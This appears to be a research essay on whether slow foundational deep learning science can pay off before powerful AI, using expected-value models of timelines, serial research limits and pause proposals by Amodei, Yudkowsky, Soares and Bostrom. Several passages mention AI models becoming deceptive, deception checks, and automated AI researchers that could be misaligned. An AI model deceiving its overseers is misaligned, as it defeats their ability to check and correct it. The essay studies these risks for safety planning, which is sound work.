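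The November forecasts are much worse for slow research, but they are also bad for the two-year project. If there is a 35 to 65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028, a project ending in December 2028 has at most a 35 to 65% chance of finishing before that AI arrives. Suppose its chance is 40% and the ten-year project's is 5%. The ten-year project would then have to be worth eight times as much to break even. If it were worth only five times as much, its expected value would be 0.25, compared with 0.4 for the two-year project, counting the value of a completed two-year project as 1. Projects that take a few months would gain the most relative to the others. But these forecasts largely leave out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, which could account for much of the chance that powerful AI arrives late enough for slow research to finish.

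### Should the work start now or later?

A late deadline is not by itself a reason to start today. If the deadline is 20 years away and the research takes ten, someone could wait nine years and still finish in time. With $s = 0$, starting now rather than in five years adds value only if the deadline falls between 10 and 15 years from now, which never happens in the worked example. Ord's median of 2038 is inside that window, so on his forecast a five-year delay would meaningfully reduce the expected value of the research.

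In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord wrote that the main reason to wait before working on existential risks, such as human extinction, is nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may later find that AI was not the biggest risk, or that a different part of the problem mattered more. They may also find that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that better tools would have made it much easier.

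Ord also gave four reasons to work early. One is course setting, which means finding out whether an effort is going in the right direction, since a correction is worth more the sooner it comes. Another is self-improvement, such as education or better organisation, since people can use lasting gains in ability for longer if they make them early. A third is growth, which means using labour now to get more labour later. He suggested that an hour spent building a movement early on could produce a hundred hours of work in the future.

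Serial depth, the need to do some work in sequence, is the reason for starting early that is most relevant to foundational science. If a risk calls for a lot of new and deep research, starting early avoids crowding too many people into the final years. But this was the factor Ord felt least certain about. The business examples he knew needed a couple of years at most, and he did not know how the benefit compared with the danger of working on the wrong problem.

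Ord guessed that specific research done at the time could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He recommended focusing on course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade, and doing more of the specific research after that. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or attract academics to the subject.

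That decade is over, and nearsightedness is now a weaker objection. In 2014 nobody could have studied the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, because it did not exist. Researchers now have large models to experiment on and know much more about which problems they cause. The expected wait for powerful AI is also shorter. Ord based his advice on a survey in which AI experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, more than 25 years away at the time.

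The objection still has some force, because a ten-year project pays off in the futures where AI has had the most time to change. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord suggests that people who take long timelines seriously should be less keen on approaches tailored to today's world. If there is a 40% chance that AI in 20 years will work too differently for the slow project's results to apply, the project's value falls from 1.0 to 0.6 on the early forecast and from 3.0 to 1.8 on the late one. This is a reason to prefer general theories of learning to theories of one network design. Singular learning theory, for instance, might still apply after a change of architecture that made a detailed account of transformers useless.

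Some foundational research also helps the field grow. Ord's 2026 list of work that takes years to produce benefits includes foundational research, founding a research field, training students and completing a PhD. A project to explain how networks learn can do all of these. If its students later move to more urgent safety work, they will have benefited from the training even if the theory comes too late.

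### A five-year book and a ten-year theory

Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk, because he thought AI might be too close. He now considers it one of the best things he has done. For a while afterwards he thought it was too late to write another book, but he has since changed his mind.

He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan it, find a publisher and wait for readers to act on it. He forecasts about a one in five chance that transformative AI comes within five years. That leaves a book with 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had (the formula with $P = 0.8$ and $s = 0$). A 20% loss rarely changes which project is best, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next one.

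The longer research takes to become useful, the larger the discount. On Ord's forecast, a ten-year research project that starts now keeps somewhat more than half its value. It would keep less than half if companies didn't use a method based on the theory until October 2040, one of the possible dates worked out earlier. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, even the book would lose about half its value. The book example is a good reason not to rule out a project over a one in five chance of failure, but it doesn't show that a decade of theory is worth starting.

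Ord guesses that if a project that took 5 to 10 years to pay off seemed to be someone's best option, it would still be their best option about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. He thinks people working on transformative AI probably undervalue such projects. But he also points out that AI safety is likely to be more neglected now than later, so direct work done today has an advantage that the formula leaves out. In some cases he expects this advantage to matter more than the chance of missing the deadline. A funder could account for it by giving the fast project a higher $V$.

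### If the deadline is gradual

The worked example treats the deadline as a single moment, so a result has full value if it arrives the day before and none if it arrives the day after. Ord compares the arrival of very advanced AI to hikers walking up into a cloud. They start clearly below it and are later clearly inside it, but they can't point to the step at which they entered.

Slow research can be worth more if its results lose value gradually after powerful AI arrives, instead of all at once. Suppose the value of a result falls evenly to zero over the four years after arrival, perhaps because people can still correct the first systems for a while. If powerful AI comes in year 8, a ten-year project finishes two years late and keeps half its value. Its expected value on the early forecast rises from 1.0 to 5 × (0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 1.75. If AI comes in year 3, the project finishes seven years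 late and is still worth nothing.

But if companies settle the design of a system two years before powerful AI arrives, the deadlines at 3, 8 and 20 years become 1, 6 and 18. On the early forecast, the slow ten-year project is still worth 1.0, but the fast two-year project falls to 0.5 because it now misses the first deadline, as the slow one already did.

Setting $s = 0$ almost certainly undervalues the slow project, since partial theories such as μP have been useful. On the early forecast, the slow project's expected value would rise by 0.4 for each tenth of its value that it keeps if left unfinished. The fast project's expected value would not change, because it always finishes in the example.

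### If AI speeds up the science too

The calculation so far also assumes that the research takes ten years however AI develops, which is hard to reconcile with the newest forecasts. Lifland and colleagues expect powerful AI soon largely because AI is speeding up AI research, and some of the same tools could speed up research into how networks learn. A ten-year lag based on human effort leaves out that possible speedup, so comparing it with their dates is inconsistent.

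A small change to the model corrects this. Let $L$ be the payoff lag and $D$ the time to the deadline, both at the pace of research before AI began to help. If AI makes progress towards the deadline $a$ times faster and the science $b$ times faster, the project finishes in time when

$$\frac{L}{b} < \frac{D}{a}$$

Suppose $a = 3$. The deadlines at 3, 8 and 20 years shift to 1 year, 2 years and 8 months, and 6 years and 8 months. If the science also goes three times faster, the slow project takes 3 years and 4 months. It still finishes before only the last deadline, so it is worth 1.0 on the early forecast, as before. If the science doesn't speed up at all, the project takes ten years and misses every deadline. If it goes four times faster, the project takes two and a half years and meets the last two deadlines, which raises its value to 2.5.

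The slow project's chances change only if AI speeds up theory more or less than it speeds up the work that brings the deadline closer. The real speed-up would probably grow over time instead of starting at threefold, which favors work that can wait until the tools are at their best. But if powerful AI comes soon for some other reason, such as a cheap new way to train it, the deadline moves closer without any speed-up in the science.

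The evidence on $b$ is thin. METR assessed the development of AI models, not theory, and much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers. The papers that reviewers rejected in the study by Kapoor and colleagues suggest that AI has so far been less useful when researchers must also choose the question. Deep learning science involves both kinds of work. An AI system can train a thousand small networks, fit a scaling law to the results and check its predictions on a larger network. It is harder to check whether a proposed definition of a feature is right, and an inspection method might depend on that definition.

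## Can the science be finished sooner by adding researchers, human or AI?

A ten-year project might take less time if more people joined it, or if AI systems did much of the work. The time saved depends on the project's serial time, which is the time taken by steps that must be done one after another, because extra researchers can only divide up independent steps.

### Soares's toy model

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares made this point in 2022 with invented numbers. In his example, aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel, for instance with 180 people working for five years. The other 100 fall into four parts that can run side by side, but each part takes 25 years no matter how many people work on it, because each step builds on the one before. A couple of hundred people could therefore finish in 25 years, and even ten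 thousand could not finish sooner.

If powerful AI is 26 years away, the serial parts will be finished with a year to spare. If some piece of research brings powerful AI forward by two years, the serial parts will be finished a year too late, even if that research also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work. Soares concluded that calendar time is the scarce resource, and that safety researchers make a bad trade when they give it up for parallel progress.

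He thinks the work of observing how current AI systems behave is fairly easy to divide among many people, but work that needs a theory or the right concepts has to be done more in sequence. He doubts that anyone gets something like general relativity without a researcher going away for several years to rethink the basics. In the worst case, a field has to train a new generation on flawed concepts before anyone can see what is wrong with them. If it has to do that three times, five years won't be enough, however many people join at the end.

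One commenter objected that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which may be the most serial work people do, whereas engineering has often sped up a lot in wartime. A defender of Soares replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what to build. The first commenter also pointed out that people may not know which work is serial until some of the parallel work is done.

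A third objection, which matters most for the model's conclusion, is that the 25-year parts may not all be necessary. Methods that are only good enough for AI of about human ability might keep those systems under control, and the systems could then help develop methods for their successors. Soares's arithmetic is right if safety requires a theory that has to be developed serially, but it isn't evidence that safety requires one.

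### Do researchers "stack"?

In 2023 Soares added that alignment researchers "don't seem to stack", meaning that a team four times as large doesn't finish in a quarter of the time. In his experience, talented newcomers start a new line of research instead of speeding up an existing one. He thought good colleagues and support staff might double the speed of one leading researcher, but he had tried and failed to get several leading researchers to work in the same direction. In his toy model, every line of research takes exactly 30 years to succeed, so starting more of them doesn't bring the first success forward.

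That result depends on each line taking a fixed 30 years. One commenter noted that it disappears if success is partly luck. Suppose each line has the same chance of succeeding in any year and takes 30 years on average. With $n$ independent lines, the first success comes after $30/n$ years on average, which is as fast as if everyone had stacked perfectly. With ten lines, that is three years.

Adding researchers would probably shorten the wait for a lucky attempt, but not the minimum time each attempt needs. If every line of research needs at least 20 years, and luck adds another ten on average, one line takes about 30 years to succeed, while ten independent lines produce a first success after about 20 + 10/10 = 21 years. Failed attempts also help newcomers, who can read about a dead end instead of spending years on it.

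### The speed-up rule

Both of Soares's arguments are versions of a general rule. If helpers make the parallel part of a project $k$ times faster, then

$$\text{total time} = \text{serial part} + \frac{\text{parallel part}}{k}$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Duraisamy (2025) applies it to science in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, showing that if AI makes 40% of the work 90 times faster, the work as a whole gets done only about 65% faster.

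If a ten-year project includes four years of serial work, adding researchers can't shorten those four years. If the other six years of work go ten times faster, the project takes 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 years. If they go a hundred times faster, it takes 4.06 years. The total can't fall below four years however many researchers are added, so the project can go at most two and a half times faster.

The first few added researchers can matter much more than the rest. In the earlier example of a slow project worth 5, the early forecast put the deadline at 3 years (50% likely), 8 years (30%) or 20 years (20%). Speeding up the parallel part by half is enough to finish the project in eight years, which raises its expected value from 1.0 to 2.5. Speeding it up a hundredfold adds nothing more, because the project still misses the three-year deadline. A funder with this forecast should pay for a moderately larger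 team and expect little extra benefit from a huge one.

Doubling the staff doesn't double $k$, either. People have to divide the work, keep each other informed and fit the results together, and so do AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes software projects in which each agent became more efficient as the team grew, until the effort of coordinating outweighed the gain.

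### Does AI labour escape the limit?

AI systems could also think faster than people, which would shorten the serial part. Suppose three of the four serial years are spent thinking and one is spent waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, and the parallel part also goes ten times faster, the project takes 0.3 + 1 + 0.6 = 1.9 years. Waiting for experiments then takes up more than half of the project, up from a tenth.

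Some of that wait is hard to remove. Training proceeds in steps, and each step starts from the weights that the last one produced. Developers can use more chips to process more examples at each step, and the model then needs fewer steps, but the saving runs out. Simon and colleagues describe a simple model of this trade-off that Sam McCandlish and others proposed in 2018. It can be written as

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1$$

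where $S$ is the number of steps, $E$ is the number of examples processed, and the minimum values are the fewest of each that could reach a given loss. A developer who accepts twice the minimum number of steps needs twice the minimum number of examples. To get within 10% of the minimum number of steps takes 11 times the minimum number of examples, and the cost rises accordingly. Faster chips or a better training method would help, but more chips of the same kind eventually don't.

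Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, builds this sort of limit into a model of automated research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He finds it implausible that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed, as standard models assume. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would still have to find improvements, install them and test them. In his model, research depends on whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers or what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results.

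Suppose AI fully automates AI research, and better AI means more automated researchers. Standard models then predict an explosion, with progress getting faster and faster, if past improvements in algorithms have outpaced the research effort behind them. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows. The standard prediction survives.
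2. It improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than technology in general. There is still an explosion, but a slower one.
3. It improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

He doesn't claim to know which case applies, and says that hardly anyone has studied the question. He expects a large one-time gain from automation, because new AI researchers can start with everything their colleagues know, without years of education. They also wouldn't be tempted to leave and found a competitor.

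Other economists are more confident of an explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) concludes that AI progress would become much faster if automated researchers outnumbered leading human ones by orders of magnitude. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In their simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years, and bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. But Trammell's limit could remain even after AI had taken over every task, so their result doesn't settle whether he is right.

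Experiments with AI agents have had mixed results so far. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared teams with single agents that had the same computing budget. On a web research task, agents working independently did 35% worse than one agent, while better-organised teams did slightly better than one. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents beat a single agent on three tasks out of four. The exception was improving the training of a small language model, the task most like deep learning science. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents got worse results when they could launch several training runs at once, because they spent their time fixing coordination failures.

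The tools are improving, though. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), an AI adviser that directs the other agents improves their progress while using about half a percent or less of the text the system processes. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports that agents with specialised roles and shared experience wrote code for AI chips that ran 2 to 28% faster, depending on the task, than code written by agents exploring alone. Both are examples of what Trammell calls parallelization technology.

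Much larger teams have also succeeded, but it is hard to tell how much their size contributed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) notes that the group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had about 10,000 agents working at once, and that OpenAI never tried the problem with a single agent. In Anthropic's tests of teams of one to a hundred agents on 24-hour tasks, scores rose with team size, but by less and less.

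*AIRA_2* (2026) models the measured performance of AI research agents with a formula in which adding agents and adding time both bring diminishing returns. The formula can't show whether research takes some minimum time regardless of the number of agents, because it assumes that performance approaches 100% as the number of agents grows without limit, however little time they have. Trammell disputes this assumption.

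He proposes testing this more directly by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit moves. But the problem would still be an engineering task with a clear score, and developing a theory may be more serial than that.

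### How serial is deep learning science?

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) examines how to recognise when a large, well-funded sprint could produce human-level AI. It names two conditions that help funding speed up research. Researchers need several sub-problems or approaches they can pursue at once, and quick feedback. Deep learning science does well on both. Researchers can start today on all ten open problems that Simon and colleagues list, and small models let them test ideas cheaply and quickly.

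The order of ideas mattered in the development of μP. Around 2018, theorists worked out what happens when an infinitely wide network trains under the usual scaling of its initial weights. The mathematics was very convenient, but the network's internal features barely changed during training, so this limit left out much of what people wanted to explain. The remedy was to shrink the final layer's weights in proportion to the network's width instead of the square root of its width. Three groups published this idea, the first step towards μP, at about the same time.

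Three groups had the same idea, which suggests that a fourth would not have brought it much sooner. But the work was less sequential than it looks in hindsight. The better limit appeared at about the same time as the full theory of the first one, so finding it did not require the field to try the wrong limit first and give up on it.

Work on the curvature of the loss followed a similar path. Researchers described its levelling off near $2/\eta$ in 2021. Theorists had a general account of this in 2022, and by 2025 they could model the whole course of training for several algorithms, provided that each step used the full dataset. That is a chain of at least three advances in four years, but publication dates can't show whether they needed that long or whether a few busy people took that long to get to them. Trammell suggests studying past improvements to a small language model to see which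 ones researchers could have found simultaneously and which only made sense after another. Doing the same for theory would give a better estimate than anyone has now of how much of the work must be done in sequence.

Some future steps do seem to depend on earlier ones. Researchers will probably need to define a feature before they can prove that an inspection has found all the important ones. Copies of one AI system may also be less useful for developing new concepts than for running experiments, because they tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred Einsteins would have. He expects developers to make AI teams more diverse eventually.

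Small experiments can mislead, too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a change to the transformer that saves memory. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory wasn't scarce, so its benefits weren't obvious until models grew. A theory of deception might have the same problem if deception is rare or different in small models. Researchers would then have to test the theory on large ones, which takes far longer.

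People may remain a bottleneck even if AI does most of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which the tasks that only humans can do cap research capacity, however much AI labour there is. Simon and colleagues think safety will require human oversight of AI, and that people will need a theory they can understand. People need time to read and check such a theory, and skipping this step would defeat part of the theory's purpose.

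Deep learning science is probably less serial than the alignment research Soares had in mind, because experiments can refute a bad idea within days. The figure of four serial years out of ten is only an illustration, and the true number could easily be two or seven. If it is seven, speeding up the rest of the work could save at most three years.

The deadline also depends on how serial the rest of AI research is. If AI development speeds up threefold, a deadline 8 years away arrives after 2 years and 8 months. More helpers alone can't get the ten-year project done by then, because it would still take at least four years. With faster thinking as well, it could finish in 1.9 years. But if large training runs hold back AI development more than they hold back theory, the deadline would move up by less, and theory could speed up more than AI development does.

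### Could the science bring the deadline closer?

Deep learning science might itself speed up AI, as μP already does by making large models cheaper to train. Soares wrote his toy model to argue against researchers who say their work advances AI's abilities but advances alignment more. He thinks most such work does more harm than good, because it uses up serial time in return for progress that more people could have made later.

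The size of the harm depends on how far the deadline moves. Suppose the computing power available for training grows fourfold a year, and a theory makes training 10% more efficient. Imbue's Josh Albrecht thought a disappointing theory might achieve that much at most. The gain is worth $\ln 1.1 / \ln 4$ of a year's growth, or about 25 days. If the deadline has a 10% chance per year of falling around the time other safety projects finish, moving it 25 days closer lowers their value by about 0.7%. The theory is worth having only if it contributes more than that to safety.

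The best reply to Soares is that nearly everything anyone does in AI affects timelines a little, and a small effect can be outweighed. That reply doesn't work if the effect is large. A theory that made training ten times more efficient would be worth about 20 months of growth, and at the same 10% a year, other projects would lose about 17% of their value. Soares thinks unusual research is less likely than mainstream research to speed up AI, but likely to speed it up more if it does, since nobody else would have made the discovery soon after. Deep learning theory may well be unusual research of this kind.

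He makes an exception for some theoretical alignment work, even though it could also advance AI. This work is more serial than most research, so starting it early is worth more, and he expects the people doing it to keep dangerous results private. Deep learning science is plausibly serial too, but its researchers seem less likely to withhold dangerous results, because they publish openly and aim partly to improve training.

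Defenders could say that companies would have found the same improvements by experiment anyway. That would make the research less harmful but also less useful, unless its value for safety comes from something companies wouldn't find on their own, such as a way to predict which data make a model deceptive. Theorists could concentrate on questions like that and be slower to publish results that mainly save money. But results that help safety and results that save money are not always easy to separate. The analysis behind μP showed when a network's features can develop during training, which an inspector would want to know, and it also gave companies a way to set the learning rate.

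## Would a pause or slowdown give the science time to mature?

If deep learning science needs ten years and powerful AI may arrive in three, one response is to delay powerful AI. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The science is on a path to making AI safer.
2. It will probably not get there before the deadline.
3. A pause would move the deadline back.
4. Research would continue during the pause.
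5. Companies would use the results once development resumed.

A pause helps only if the science works but would otherwise arrive too late, and by less time than the pause adds. Extra years don't help if the theory turns out to be impossible, or too shallow to help with safety. They are also unnecessary if powerful AI is 20 years away, because a ten-year project would finish anyway.

### How long a pause has to be

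The slow project from the earlier example takes ten years and is worth 5 if it finishes before the deadline. The deadline comes in 3 years (50% likely), 8 years (30%) or 20 years (20%). Without a pause, the project meets only the last deadline, so its expected value is 5 × 0.2 = 1.0. A five-year pause moves the deadlines to 8, 13 and 25 years. The project then meets the last two, and its expected value rises to 5 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 2.5. A one-year pause moves the deadlines to 4, 9 and 21 years. The project still meets only the last one, so its expected value stays at 1.0.

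In this example, two years is the shortest pause that helps, and seven years is enough to meet every deadline. A real forecast spreads the probability over many dates, so a one-year pause would usually help a little. If there were a 4% chance of a deadline between nine and ten years from now, the extra year would be worth 5 × 0.04 = 0.2.

These figures assume that research continues at its normal speed. Let $L$ be the payoff lag, $D$ the time to the deadline without a pause, $T$ the length of the pause and $f$ the speed of research during it, as a fraction of normal. The project finishes in time when

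$$L \le D + fT$$

At a quarter of normal speed, a five-year pause adds only 1.25 years of research. With the 8-year deadline, researchers complete 9.25 years of work, which is not quite enough, so the project is again worth 1.0. The gain remains only if research continues at 40% or more of its normal speed. If researchers who had been building new models switched to the science and made it 40% faster than normal, the same pause would add seven years of research. The project would then meet every deadline and be worth the full 5.

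Companies also have to use what the researchers find. After a pause they would be eager to make up for lost time, and might skip a new check that slowed them down. If that made them 40% less likely to use the finished method, its value after a five-year pause would be 1.5 instead of 2.5. Unlike a pause with a fixed end date, one that ends when companies can show that a system is safe gives them a reason to use the science.

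### Three proposals

In 2025 Amodei proposed using a lead over China to give interpretability research more time. He wanted the US to enforce its limits on chip exports to China, which he thought could put democracies one or two years ahead. They could then use part of that lead to make interpretability more reliable before building the most powerful AI. If the US and China reached powerful AI at the same time, he expected geopolitical pressure to make any slowdown essentially impossible.

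Two years would not have closed the gap of at least three years between his dates for powerful AI and for reliable inspection. But he said only that powerful AI might arrive that early, and he argued that each advance in interpretability helps even if the full "brain scan" isn't ready. His proposal makes more sense for a field with useful partial results than for a theory that has to be complete to be useful.

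Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who devised the toy model of serial research, want a far longer stop. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would almost certainly kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes their proposal as a treaty of unlimited duration. He adds that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with help from genetically engineered geniuses.

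A treaty that held would give deep learning science enough time to mature, but it could also stop some of the research. Bostrom writes that Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better AI algorithms. The work that led to μP was partly research into better algorithms, so regulators would have to decide which theories of training to allow. A long treaty would also make starting now less urgent, since someone who began the ten-year project a decade later would still finish in time.

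Bostrom does not endorse a particular policy, but he is most sympathetic to a short pause after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most intellectual tasks, and before they deploy it widely. Developers would use the time to study the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and correct it.

| Proposal | Time it would buy | Main use of the time | Value of the slow project in the example |
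|---|---|---|---|
| Spend part of a national lead | Up to one or two years | Make inspection more reliable | 1.0, or 2.5 with the full two years |
| Treaty of unlimited duration | Decades or more | Avoid superintelligence until people can build it safely | 5.0, if the treaty holds and allows the research |
| Short pause once AGI exists | Usually months to a few years | Test and correct the finished system | 1.0 if under two years and people do the research |

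### Bostrom's model of the best delay

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. A patient who waits may get a safer operation, but may also die before having it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks that superintelligence could cure disease and ageing if it goes well. His basic model looks for the launch date that gives people now alive the longest expected remaining life. It has four inputs:

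- $m_0$, the yearly risk of death before launch. He sets it at 1/40, because people now alive have about 40 years left on average.
- $m_1$, the yearly risk after a successful launch. He sets it at 1/1,400, roughly the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country.
- $P_0$, the chance that launching today would kill everyone.
- $r$, the fraction of the remaining AI risk that safety research removes each year.

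If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, people would gain life expectancy from a launch whenever $(1 - P_0) \times 1400 > 40$. That is true of any risk below about 97%. But waiting may be better still, as long as another year of research lowers the AI risk by enough to make up for the people who die that year. Maximising life expectancy gives a level of risk at which it is best to stop waiting:

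$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + k}, \qquad k = -\ln(1 - r)$$

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, $P^*$ is about 19%. It takes 9.4 years to get there from a starting risk of 50%. The best delay for other values is:

| Risk removed per year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
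| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes the most sense when the science progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is very fast, a long delay is unnecessary, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile unless the risk is extreme. With a starting risk of 50%, a science that removed 10% of the risk each year would justify waiting about as long as Simon and colleagues expect their theory to take, while one that removed 1% a year would not justify waiting at all. Nobody has measured how quickly deep learning science, or safety research as a whole, reduces the risk.

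Foundational research may not reduce risk this smoothly. A theory could have little effect for years and then enable a check that removes a lot of risk at once. With Bostrom's death rates, waiting five years for such a check benefits people now alive if the check cuts the risk from 50% to below about 44%, or from 20% to below about 10%. If the risk starts at 5%, even a check that eliminates it isn't worth a five-year wait for them.

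The best delay also depends on how much longer superintelligence would let people live. For a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a best delay of 9.4 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the best delay would be between 19 and 20 years. Other changes to the 9.4-year case have less effect. If people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, the best delay rises to 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, it falls to 6.7.

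A bigger limitation is that the model counts only the interests of people now alive. In a version where people also care less about extra years the more they already have, the best delay in the same case is 8.4 years, after which developers would launch with a 20.6% chance of killing everyone. This can be the best choice in the model because many people now alive would die during a longer wait. But extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, while a delay of a few decades would harm them very little.

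Bostrom leaves that perspective for future work, and notes that his 2003 paper found even very long delays could be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. So for anyone who gives much weight to future people, the short delays in his results are a poor argument against a long pause. People now alive would also disagree about timing, because the old or seriously ill have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy.

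A later version of the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lets the rate of safety progress change over time. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and research removes 5% of the remaining risk per year until then. Once AGI exists, progress speeds up because researchers can study the real system and use its help. The rate jumps to 70% a year for about four months, then falls to 25% for a year, 5% for the next five years, and 2% after that. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years, which is when the fast progress ends. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan would be to build it as quickly as possible and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

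Bostrom chose these rates for illustration, and they largely determine the result. Fundamental alignment research belongs to the last period, when only 2% of the remaining risk disappears each year, so waiting for it brings little benefit in the model. Someone who thinks reliable inspection depends on a theory of training would expect much less progress in the first 16 months and more later, and would therefore calculate a longer optimal pause.

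### Reasons a pause might not help

The models that researchers most need to understand may not exist yet. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives this as a reason why safety research would progress more slowly before AGI, since nobody yet knows which algorithms AGI will use. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the case for a strategy that OpenAI once favoured, though its writers don't fully accept it. The essay argues that a month of safety work is worth more during takeoff, when AI is becoming extremely powerful, than before it. One commenter guessed that a month of alignment research would be worth ten times as much then.

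Going without more capable models during a pause would hinder deep learning science less than most safety work. Researchers are far from understanding the models they already have, and they can study many of the open problems in small networks, as they did with superposition. But if dangerous deception appears only in more capable systems, researchers would have nothing to test a deception check on during a pause. They might complete much of the theory in that time and still need some time afterward to build the safety method.

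Another objection is that chips and algorithms could keep improving while large training runs are stopped, which would let companies make a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that this could be riskier than steady progress, partly because society would have had no chance to adapt to the systems in between. In the worst case, people could eventually build dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware, and no government could control them.

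It would also shorten the time gained. A commenter on the takeoff essay assumed that hardware and algorithms contribute about equally to AI progress and that hardware keeps improving during a pause. On that assumption, gaining six months now means losing three months later. A five-year pause would delay the deadline by 2.5 years, which is still enough to raise the slow project from 1.0 to 2.5. The gain disappears if companies make up more than three of the five years. Governments could reduce this effect by limiting chip production too. Another commenter thought this would be easier than controlling software, because making advanced chips depends on a fragile supply chain that spans several countries.

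Rivals may also refuse to stop. If safety research must be ready before any company deploys a dangerous system, a leading company that pauses alone can delay that deadline only until the next company catches up. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as writing that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A government moratorium could last longer, but work might move to less cautious countries, or into military programmes if the rules exempt national security. An international agreement might prevent this, but it would need enforcement, and some countries might cheat.

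Bostrom suggests that a limited agreement might be more practical. If the US and China were level in AI, they could stop large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centres were idle. Amodei argued in 2025 that a slowdown is impossible without a lead. Inspections answer part of this argument, because neither side would have to trust the other's word. The agreement would still be hard to negotiate. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

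Finally, people may not spend the added time on slow research. Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. According to Constantin, it is using the time to protect the models' weights from theft and improve their alignment. More than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior people who had worked on making models more capable, are moving to alignment, security and safeguards. This is evidence that a delay can bring more people into safety work. But with six weeks available, the company chose problems it could make progress on in that time.

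A pause of several years would give researchers more reason to start long projects, provided they knew in advance how long it would last. If governments extended it a few months at a time, each extension would favour another round of short projects. Academic theorists would benefit either way, since they could continue their existing work, but their funding might shrink because some of it comes from AI companies, whose income might fall during a long pause. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists a recession among the possible side effects of a pause.

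### Before or after automated researchers?

Once AI systems can do most of the research, each month of a pause could produce much more science, which would make $f$ greater than 1 in the formula above. If automated researchers worked five times as fast as people, a one-year pause would add five years' worth of research and raise the slow project from 1.0 to 2.5.

Steps that must happen in order limit this gain but do not remove it. In the earlier example of a ten-year project with four years of serial work, adding helpers could make the project at most 2.5 times faster. At that rate, a one-year pause adds 2.5 years of research, enough to meet the 8-year deadline. But if people need most of the year to check what the AI systems produce, the late pause loses much of its advantage. They might have good reason to check carefully, since the automated researchers could be misaligned.

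A late pause may also be harder to keep. By then the same systems could probably speed up AI development, so a company that paused would be giving up the systems' most profitable use. Amodei now recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen. Such a rule would also have to define which deep learning science counts as improving later models.

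The takeoff essay suggests that agreement is easier early on, while only a few companies are at the frontier and their enormous computing needs make them easy to identify. But Bostrom worries that if nothing bad happens, people will see an early pause as pointless and be less willing to pause again when it matters more.

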